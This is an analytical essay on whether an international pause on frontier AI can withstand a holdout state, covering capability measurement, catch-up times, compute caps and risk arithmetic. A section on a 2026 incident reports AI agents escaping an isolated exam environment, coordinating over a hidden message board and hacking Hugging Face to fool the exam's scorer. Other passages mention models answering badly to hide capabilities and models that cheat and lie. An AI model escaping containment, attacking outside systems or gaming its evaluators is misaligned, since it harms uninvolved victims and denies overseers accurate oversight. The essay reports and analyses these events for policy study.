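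Outside analysts disagree about how informative METR's estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because everyday work is messier than a benchmark, but a gap this large would let one government argue that a model had passed a limit while another argued that it was nowhere near it.

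Anthropic's threshold shows that even a fairly precise definition doesn't produce a clear event like a nuclear test. Its safety policy describes "dramatic acceleration" as capabilities improving twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly responsible. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it.

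That evidence was in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Anthropic's policy uses a slightly different comparison, which may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

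Cotra then estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers' work. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with this estimate, but each step of the calculation adds uncertainty. Seismologists also use a formula to estimate a bomb's yield, but they already know that there was an explosion.

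Readers of Anthropic's filings at least know that the question exists. A holdout has no duty to publish a threshold or invite METR to evaluate its models, and it can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

An accident might reveal an AI holdout as a test explosion reveals a nuclear one. The best evidence is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity exam, broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the exam's automatic scorer worked so they could fool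 it.

The technical report by OpenAI makes it possible to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training | A team at OpenAI sees some of it |
| 27 June | An alarm leads to the agents' hidden message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face finds a break-in but not its source |
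| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, without a culprit |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it with its own agents | The two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

Eight weeks passed between the first escape and the public explanation. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. The companies made the connection only after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, though perhaps not quickly.

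The incident gave outsiders their first good look at a model that OpenAI had never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, so no one could have anticipated its behaviour from its size.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and saw more than a thousand full transcripts, far better access than most outsiders get. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the escapes in May, and could redact what it considered confidential. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

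The incident changed minds in the industry. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranks it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI and reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development afterwards. But Amodei, who cites it as one of his two reasons for pacing, admits that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Governments responded mostly with talks and, two months later, a US-China channel for reporting incidents.

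A holdout's accident would probably reveal less. OpenAI had to consider customers, investors and American law when it decided to disclose its accident, while a secret government laboratory would have strong reasons to keep quiet. If the laboratory's AI agents damaged only its own computers, other countries might never hear of it. If they attacked a foreign company, the victim might take it for a skilled break-in by ordinary hackers. An accident large enough to convince everyone might do the harm that a pause is supposed to prevent.

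### Releases, benchmarks and unexplained feats

Releasing a model is the most convincing voluntary signal, because anyone can try it. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value. Investors and governments learned from the release that a Chinese developer was closer to the frontier than many had assumed.

It still differed from a test explosion in two ways. First, DeepSeek had published the model R1 was built on a month before, and few people outside the field had noticed. Second, a release comes after the capability already exists. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the public didn't know what it could do. If a laboratory used an unreleased model to speed up its own research during such a period, the release might come after the most dangerous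 stage.

Benchmark results are weaker evidence because a holdout can choose which ones to publish. It can also train a model on the questions to inflate its score, or have the model answer badly to hide its capabilities. Independent testers can correct for some of this, but only if they have access to the model.

A sudden run of scientific discoveries or skilled cyberattacks might also give a holdout away, but such feats would be hard to interpret. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents found several previously unknown software flaws, but human experts find such flaws too. A careful government could disguise the source of its success. In the Second World War, when the Allies located a convoy by breaking German codes, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it so that the Germans would blame the plane. Britain kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s.

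### When a holdout would show itself

A company that wants to sell its model must show it to customers, so a commercial holdout will usually reveal itself. Even then it might sell a weaker version and keep the best one for its own research.

A government that wants to deter its enemies has a harder choice. South Africa planned to keep its bombs secret at first, hint at them privately to Western governments if it faced invasion, and test one openly if that failed. In 1987 it put up a building over one of its old test shafts, partly so that foreign intelligence services would notice. Secrecy avoided sanctions while the country was safe, and a test would have made the threat believable in an emergency.

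An AI holdout could copy the first part of this plan more easily than the last. To prove that its model could cripple a rival's computers, it would have to demonstrate an attack, and the rival could then fix the flaws it used. A claim without a demonstration might look like a bluff. Revealing a lead would also draw attention to data centres that are easy to find and hard to defend, before the model had given its owner any protection. Competitors would also learn that the result was possible, which is valuable information.

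A state seeking a military advantage would therefore probably stay silent about its programme until it felt secure. Participants in a pause have most reason to worry about this kind of holdout, which is also the least likely to make an announcement like North Korea's.

### Triggers set in advance

Members of a pause should not expect one event to force them to act, so they would need to agree beforehand on what justifies action. Two American laws on nuclear weapons show how much the choice of trigger matters.

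The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1989, despite growing evidence to the contrary, while Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Bush refused in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. A 1994 law instead required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed sanctions two days later. He eased many of them within months, so an automatic trigger can force a first response but doesn't guarantee that it will last.

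A rule based on judging a model's capability would resemble the Pressler Amendment, because each government could interpret the evidence as it found convenient. Negotiators could reduce this problem by naming the test, the tester and the limit in the agreement. They would also have to allow for measurement error. If they believed that models with a time horizon above 40 hours were too dangerous, and measurements could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the rule would have to apply from a measured 40 ÷ 2.3, or about 17 hours. At the rate of progress METR reports, that might mean stopping four or five months earlier than necessary. Developers would object, with reason, but waiting for certainty would risk stopping several months too late.

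The trigger for responding to a holdout has to be something outsiders can see without its help, so members of the pause could agree on a rule about buildings. A site with 320,000 H100s can perform a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 90 days. If a country outside the pause opened a site that large and refused to let inspectors in, members would treat the run as finished 90 days later and respond as they had agreed. That date would be the same for every government and would serve in place of the date of a test explosion.

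The rule would sometimes be wrong, because the chips might only be serving customers, but the holdout could correct that mistake by admitting inspectors. The more serious problem is that a rule about buildings would miss a holdout that retrained an existing model the way OpenAI trained the one in the Hugging Face incident. That model's danger came from its training and had little to do with its size.

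## How fast capability reaches a holdout

The time members would have to respond to a holdout depends on how quickly the holdout can match the leaders' existing capabilities. Nuclear weapons spread slowly. The Soviet Union, the fastest follower, needed four years to match the first American bomb. The best Chinese AI models are usually less than a year behind the best American ones, and anyone can download some of those Chinese models.

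### Ten nuclear powers in 61 years

The dates marked "about" are common estimates for states that had a usable bomb before they tested one, or never openly tested.

| State | First bomb | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | about 1967 | 22 |
| India | 1974 | 29 |
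| South Africa | about 1979 | 34 |
| Pakistan | about 1988 | 43 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 |

On average, a new nuclear power appeared every seven years, partly because most states able to build a bomb chose not to. Those that tried also needed a long time, and later programmes were no faster than the first. The United States took three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942, China almost ten from its decision in 1955, and Pakistan about sixteen from 1972.

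Secrecy was only part of what kept other countries from building a bomb. Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it, yet historians usually think the spying saved only a year or two. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design a bomb from public sources. After about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Secrecy did slow Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project until an American law cut them off in 1946.

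Making the uranium and plutonium took far more money and labour than designing the bomb. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4% to Los Alamos. A state that knew everything the scientists at Los Alamos knew would still have had to build similar plants and get them to run reliably. A. Q. Khan brought Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975, and the country still needed more than a decade to build a bomb.

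In AI the expensive step is training, and anyone who obtains the finished model can skip it.

### How far behind the followers are

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and measures the gap as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

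Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 run from about one month to nine, largely because analysts use different tests. In April CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had reset the race overnight. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark on which some American models came close to 90%. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers also found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. Skill at mathematics and cyberattacks is more relevant to a pause than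 skill at building web pages.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, shows how much the choice of index matters. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that gives heavy weight to short coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader one. Both figures may be too low, because American companies test their models for longer before release and may hold back their best ones. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, with six as the best guess. The newest estimate comes from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Seven months is therefore still a reasonable figure to work with.

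Chinese state media prefer to express the performance gap as a percentage, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap of that size can still represent months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, a score of 158 is 3% below a score of 163, and the frontier has needed about four months to rise by five points.

Each month of lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. A seven-month lag is almost two doublings, so if the leader's model can do tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, the follower's can do tasks that take about six.

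The important number for a pause is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which can be longer than the usual measure of the gap. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were four months behind on average, but eight points behind on the index. At 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, gaining eight points takes almost seven months. scaling01 made a similar calculation for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If Chinese progress stayed on trend, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The trends of the two fastest Chinese developers pointed to late December, a little under nine months after it.

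### How capability travels

The easiest way for a holdout to learn is from published research. Leading American companies now publish little about their methods, but competitors can still see from their products what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, along with its method. R1 scores higher than o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, on Epoch AI's index.

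A country can run an open-weight model without having trained it. The four-month lag of open-weight models in early 2026 therefore applied to every country with enough chips to run them, including those with no AI industry. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish on 27 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s. Those chips cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices. A government that downloads such a model can use and retrain it, but would need much more hardware to produce the next one.

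Competitors can still copy capability from a developer that keeps its weights private through distillation, because customers see what the model writes. Chinese companies can reach American models through "transfer stations", relay services that hide who is asking. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies, which total at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of these exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, over about six weeks in spring 2026. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

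These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they don't show how much the competitors gained. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 44.8 million exchanges come to about 90 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used in a large model's first phase of training. Their value would come from their quality, since a weaker model can learn from them how a stronger one solves hard problems. SCSP itself cautions that the shrinking gap doesn't prove distillation was the cause. By its reading of Epoch AI's chart, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, more than a year before the Alibaba campaign. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers, but good engineering and published research must explain much of their progress.

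A holdout that stole a leading model's weights would close the gap at once. A one-gigabit internet connection could carry Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in a little over three hours, and a private American model may not be much larger. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Nobody knows reliably how often governments steal weights, since they have good reason to hide it. A pause would not remove the risk, because the leaders' best models would still be on their servers.

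Methods spread when researchers change employers, and sometimes when employees copy files. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. No one has measured how many months a follower saves by hiring these researchers or obtaining such files.

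Algorithmic progress is the only channel with a well-known measured rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3), which is consistent with the threefold rate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

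Comparisons between single models can give much larger numbers. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same six months later with 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. That ratio overstates how much methods in general improved in those six months, because Grok 4 used more compute than its level required. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with less than a seventh of the compute. Moonshot could also learn from other developers' published work and perhaps from their models. A follower can therefore often reach a known level with far less compute than the first developer used.

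### If the leaders stop

Suppose the leaders stop and a follower continues. If it is L months behind and moves at a fraction s of its old speed, it draws level after L/s months. A follower seven months behind that keeps its old speed needs

7 ÷ 1 = 7 months,

and at half speed it needs

7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months.

Half speed is plausible because part of the follower's old speed came from having a leader to follow. As scaling01 notes, catching up is easier than finding new capabilities, since a developer can see from the frontier which direction to take. After a halt, there would be no new American models to imitate and fewer new papers.

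A rough calculation suggests how much this help matters. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and leading developers have increased their training compute about 4.5-fold a year. If compute alone decided the gap, China would be

ln 7 / ln 4.5 = 1.3 years

behind, or more than 15 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly reckoned in 2025 that a tenfold lead in compute was worth one to two years. It described a Chinese plan to "fast follow", using smuggled chips and copied technology to keep the gap manageable. The measured gap is about half of what compute alone would predict. Copying probably explains some of the difference, though a country's total stock of chips is only a loose guide to the size of its largest training run.

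But the holdout would not lose this help when the pause began. Existing American models would stay on sale under most proposals, so it could keep distilling them until it had nothing more to gain. The leaders could restrict access, but they have not managed to keep Chinese developers out so far. Catching up would therefore probably take closer to seven months than fourteen. The larger slowdown would come later, when the holdout had reached the frontier and had to advance on its own.

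### How long a compute cap lasts

A cap on training compute also buys a limited amount of time. Suppose that a dangerous model would take C FLOP to train today and that better methods divide this figure by g each year. After t years the model takes C/g^t. The cap stops preventing it when that amount has fallen to the cap, which happens after

T = ln(C/cap) / ln(g) years.

Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the 10^24 FLOP cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. If a dangerous model needed that much compute, the cap would hold for 5.7 years with a yearly gain of 3, and for 15.3 years with a gain of 1.5. The table gives T in years for this ratio and two others.

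| C/cap | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 15.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The top row matters because C should be the least compute that can train the model, and the first developer can use far more. A model at Grok 4's level is 500 times over the cap if C is Grok 4's own training compute, but only about six times over if C is Kimi K2.5's. In the second case, at a yearly gain of 3, the cap would stop excluding the model in less than two years. The lower rows are a better guide to superintelligence, whose C is unknown, because a model well beyond today's frontier would have no low-compute version to copy.

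Lowering the cap adds little time. At a yearly gain of 3, a cap ten times lower lasts only 2.1 years longer. Reducing the yearly gain from 3 to 1.5 adds almost ten years in the middle row. This is the best argument for restricting research as well as compute, as Scher and colleagues propose. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would also slow research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

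The formula assumes that g stays constant. It could fall during a pause, since researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a cap would rule out many of these. It could also rise if AI does more of the research. A cap on training also doesn't limit the compute used to run a model, so users could get better results from a small model by using more compute on each question.

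A shortage of chips limits a holdout's training runs just as the cap limits those of members. If a state could muster 10^26 FLOP for a training run and a dangerous model needed 5 × 10^28, the ratio would again be 500. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would close the gap in 5.7 years, even if the state never bought another chip. Its own researchers would be free to look for those methods, but a research ban among members would slow them because they would have fewer foreign results to copy.

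### What partial pauses buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. The catch-up model gives the same result if the company starts six months behind and its speed doesn't change. At half speed, catching up would take a year. On scaling01's forward-looking figures, it would take nine to eleven months if Chinese progress kept to its trend. But the estimate covers only the time until China reaches today's frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that superintelligence may be much further away.

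They expect a halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last until the next closest developer catches up, "likely in a couple of years". This figure is harder to check because no other country has a developer at the frontier. One candidate is France's Mistral, whose Medium 3 model, from May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had passed that level eight months earlier, though the uncertainty around Mistral's score is large. A new competitor could also skip years of work by starting from open-weight Chinese models.

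So a lack of knowledge would probably not hold a third country back for two years. A lack of buildings might not either. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and the fastest planned one of about a gigawatt is due to take twelve. The estimate of a couple of years therefore depends mainly on access to chips. It could be too short if the United States and its allies stopped selling chips to the third country, and too long if that country already had a large stock.

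Slowing down delays capability less than stopping does. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies only to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, with help from its existing models.

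The same model gives larger effects for the waiting period that Amodei proposes, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a similar delay for superintelligence, and a 37-day delay from the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result isn't independent confirmation. The delay is longer than a single wait because every generation of models has to wait, but research continues during each wait with a model that is only slightly worse.

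These forecasts depend on how much of the progress comes from AI doing research. If larger training runs matter more than they do in the forecasting model, Anthropic's delay could set it back by closer to the full six weeks. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Companies could avoid some of the waiting by arguing that a new model was not significantly more capable than the last.

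Even six weeks is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so the United States could accept delays of this size without being overtaken. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. If American companies alone slowed down, even a one-year delay would exceed their lead by five months.

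## Whether one holdout is enough to defeat a pause

Even if a holdout can overtake a pause's members within a year or two, the pause may still be worthwhile. That depends on what the pause is for, because one refusal completely ruins some joint efforts but barely affects others.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to supply it. Economists used to assume that the amount supplied was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the supply is 16 when contributions are summed, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

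The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases follows the summation rule, because a tonne counts the same wherever it is cut. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, notes that Monaco and Montenegro could do nothing about climate change without making much difference. Inventing a polio vaccine follows the best-shot rule, because one country's success serves everybody. Eradicating polio follows the weakest-link rule, because the disease can spread again from any country that still has it, even one as small as Monaco or Montenegro.

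Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods the least, although these goods sound the hardest to supply. A country gains little by leaving the work to others when its own effort limits what everyone gets. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who contributed in turn and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts.

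Smallpox eradication worked this way. It cost about $100 million in international aid and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country was free of the disease, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last country to join an AI pause has a similar reason only if it believes the danger of frontier AI outweighs what it could gain from developing it. Otherwise, it gains the most from staying out when every other country has joined.

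### Why nuclear weapons fall in between

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't fit any of the three rules exactly. A later table by Barrett, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, lists it under "mutual restraint", meaning goods that countries supply by not doing something. The table puts securing nuclear materials under the weakest-link rule, since a thief needs only one badly guarded store.

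Each new nuclear state adds some danger, as under the summation rule. Nine armed states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and a tenth state would raise the number to 45, though most of these pairs have no quarrel. But the older arsenals still deter the newcomer, and a taboo against using nuclear weapons also reduces the danger. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, counted about eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them. Deterrence can't easily explain that record, because the other side had no bomb, and Schelling credits the taboo. The members of the NPT lost some safety when India, Pakistan and Israel armed outside it and North Korea left, but they kept most of what they wanted.

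A new nuclear state would do much more harm if it caused several others to arm. The Nation's *Reaching Zero* describes a widespread fear that North Korea and Iran would push the world past a "tipping point" and start a cascade. No other country has become a nuclear power in the twenty years since North Korea's first test, so the feared cascade has not yet happened.

### Four purposes of a pause

The most ambitious purpose of a pause is to prevent a superintelligence that escapes human control. Preventing one is a weakest-link good, because the least careful developer able to build it determines the outcome for everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that one reckless project outside the agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". A holdout that can build one therefore removes the guarantee of safety that members most wanted, though they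 still gain some delay and have fewer developers to worry about. If the holdout lacks the chips to build a superintelligence, the guarantee holds until it gets them or no longer needs as many.

Another purpose of a pause is to gain time for research on keeping AI under control. AI Impacts treats the technical part of this problem as a best-shot good, since one country could solve it and publish the answer. This can still work with a holdout, but the research has to be finished before the holdout builds something dangerous, and the holdout then has to use the results. Critics also doubt that a year of pause is worth a full year of research, because safety researchers would have to test their ideas on older models. This objection is fair for a long pause but weaker for the first year or two, when researchers would still have plenty to learn about models that already break out of test environments.

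A holdout could also keep a pause from ending as planned. Scher and colleagues would let their agreement end only under certain conditions, one of which is a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Finke points out that if such a condition requires a particular state to take part, that state gains considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts. Members could avoid this by not naming any state in the condition.

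A pause could also limit misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. How much a holdout would weaken this protection depends on what it releases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy systems that criminals can exploit. If a holdout published the weights of a dangerous model, criminals everywhere could use it, and members would lose nearly all the pause's protection against that model. If it sold access only through accounts it monitored, criminals would have a harder time misusing the model, and the pause would keep much of its benefit.

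Whether one holdout is enough to defeat a pause also depends on the kind of crime. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a disease released in one country can spread to all the others. Online fraud is closer to the summation rule, so fewer available tools would mean fewer victims even if one country kept selling them. A holdout's government also has to protect its own citizens from a pathogen, so it might reject a limit on training but still agree to rules about what its companies may release.

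The last purpose is to soften economic disruption. Scher and colleagues expect some people to support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, even if they don't worry about losing control of AI. One holdout does the least damage to this purpose, because a country's own laws largely determine how its hospitals, schools and courts use AI. Workers who compete with foreign firms, such as programmers and call-centre staff, would lose much of their protection if the holdout sold its services abroad, the same leakage that weakens carbon taxes. But even a pause with no holdouts would soften the disruption only partly, since businesses could keep replacing staff with existing models.

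### The argument that one holdout is enough

The people who most want a pause usually care most about superintelligence, for which a single holdout does the most damage. Their argument that one is enough has four premises:

1. One uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, endangers everyone.
2. A holdout can build one.
3. It would do so before anyone knows how to control it.
4. Nobody can stop it.

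Most people who accept that superintelligence endangers everyone treat the danger as a probability. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts see about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more once AI outperforms people at every task.

The best objection is that AI may be easier to control than it looks. Today's models mostly follow instructions, and developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Scher and colleagues reply that developers can't learn from those numbers why a model made a particular choice, and that models still cheat and lie despite efforts to stop them. The agents that hacked Hugging Face to fool an exam's scorer are good evidence for this reply, but only as it applies to current training methods.

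Whether a holdout can build a superintelligence depends on which country it is. MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step of chipmaking, and that an outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out. Better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, but MIRI expects that to take many years. This argument is strong if the holdout is a Gulf state or a small country. It fails if the holdout is China or the United States, because each already has the chips and the researchers.

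Nobody knows whether a holdout would build superintelligence before researchers solve the safety problem, because it is unclear how long either would take. The holdout's government might also slow down voluntarily if its own models frightened it. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on a visible warning coming early enough.

The claim that nobody can stop a holdout is easiest to dispute when the holdout is a small state, since members of the pause could use anything from sanctions to force against it. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could suppress other developers. The same methods would be far more dangerous, and less likely to work, against the United States or China.

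The premises have to hold together. Suppose someone thinks each is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

or 41%. At 50% each it is about 6%. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and still expect a pause with one holdout to prevent the disaster. But 41% would be a terrible risk to accept, so the calculation is also a good reason to work on the holdout.

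Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't prove that an incomplete pause is worse than none. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues much more fully for the danger of superintelligence than for its proposed remedy, an international treaty adopted now. A draft treaty that the paper quotes does plan for holdouts. It would require members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty.

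### How the risk grows with the number of developers

A pause with one holdout still removes every other developer from the race. If *n* developers each have an independent chance *p* of building an uncontrolled superintelligence in any year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

If p is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability over ten years is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, with two developers and 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, with five.

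| Developers | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5 | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 10 | 64% | 87% | 98% |

By these numbers, a pause would cut the ten-year risk from 64% to 18% even if one of five developers refused to join. But the remaining risk would keep growing, and over twenty years the lone holdout would pose as much risk as two developers would over ten.

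The benefit would be smaller if the holdout became more dangerous as the others stopped, perhaps by attracting their customers and researchers. If its yearly chance doubled to 4%, the ten-year risk would be 34% instead of 18%, which is still about half the risk from five developers. The holdout's chance might instead fall, since it would have no leader to copy.

Correlation between developers' chances of success matters more. Developers use similar chips and methods, so what makes superintelligence possible for one may make it possible for all. In the extreme case, they would all succeed in the same year or not at all. The ten-year risk would then be 18% whether there were five developers or one, so persuading four of the five to stop would not reduce it.

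In a milder and more realistic case, there is an even chance that current methods can't produce a superintelligence at all, and otherwise each developer has a 4% chance of producing one each year. Each developer's average chance in the first year is still 2%. Over ten years, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 44% with five developers and 17% with one. Correlation lowers the total risk, but it also lowers the benefit of going from five developers to one, from 46 percentage points to 27. One holdout therefore comes closer to being enough to defeat a pause when developers are more alike.

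### The unilateralist's curse

These calculations take each developer's chance of success as given and leave out the chance that at least one developer decides to go ahead, which also rises with the number of developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens even if everyone means well.

In their model, several people can each launch a project that affects all of them. Each one estimates its value to everybody, with some random error, and launches it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore makes the decision for the whole group. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the typical error is 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them launches it is

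1 − 0.84^N,

where N is the number of people. It is about 29% for two, 50% for four and 87% for twelve.

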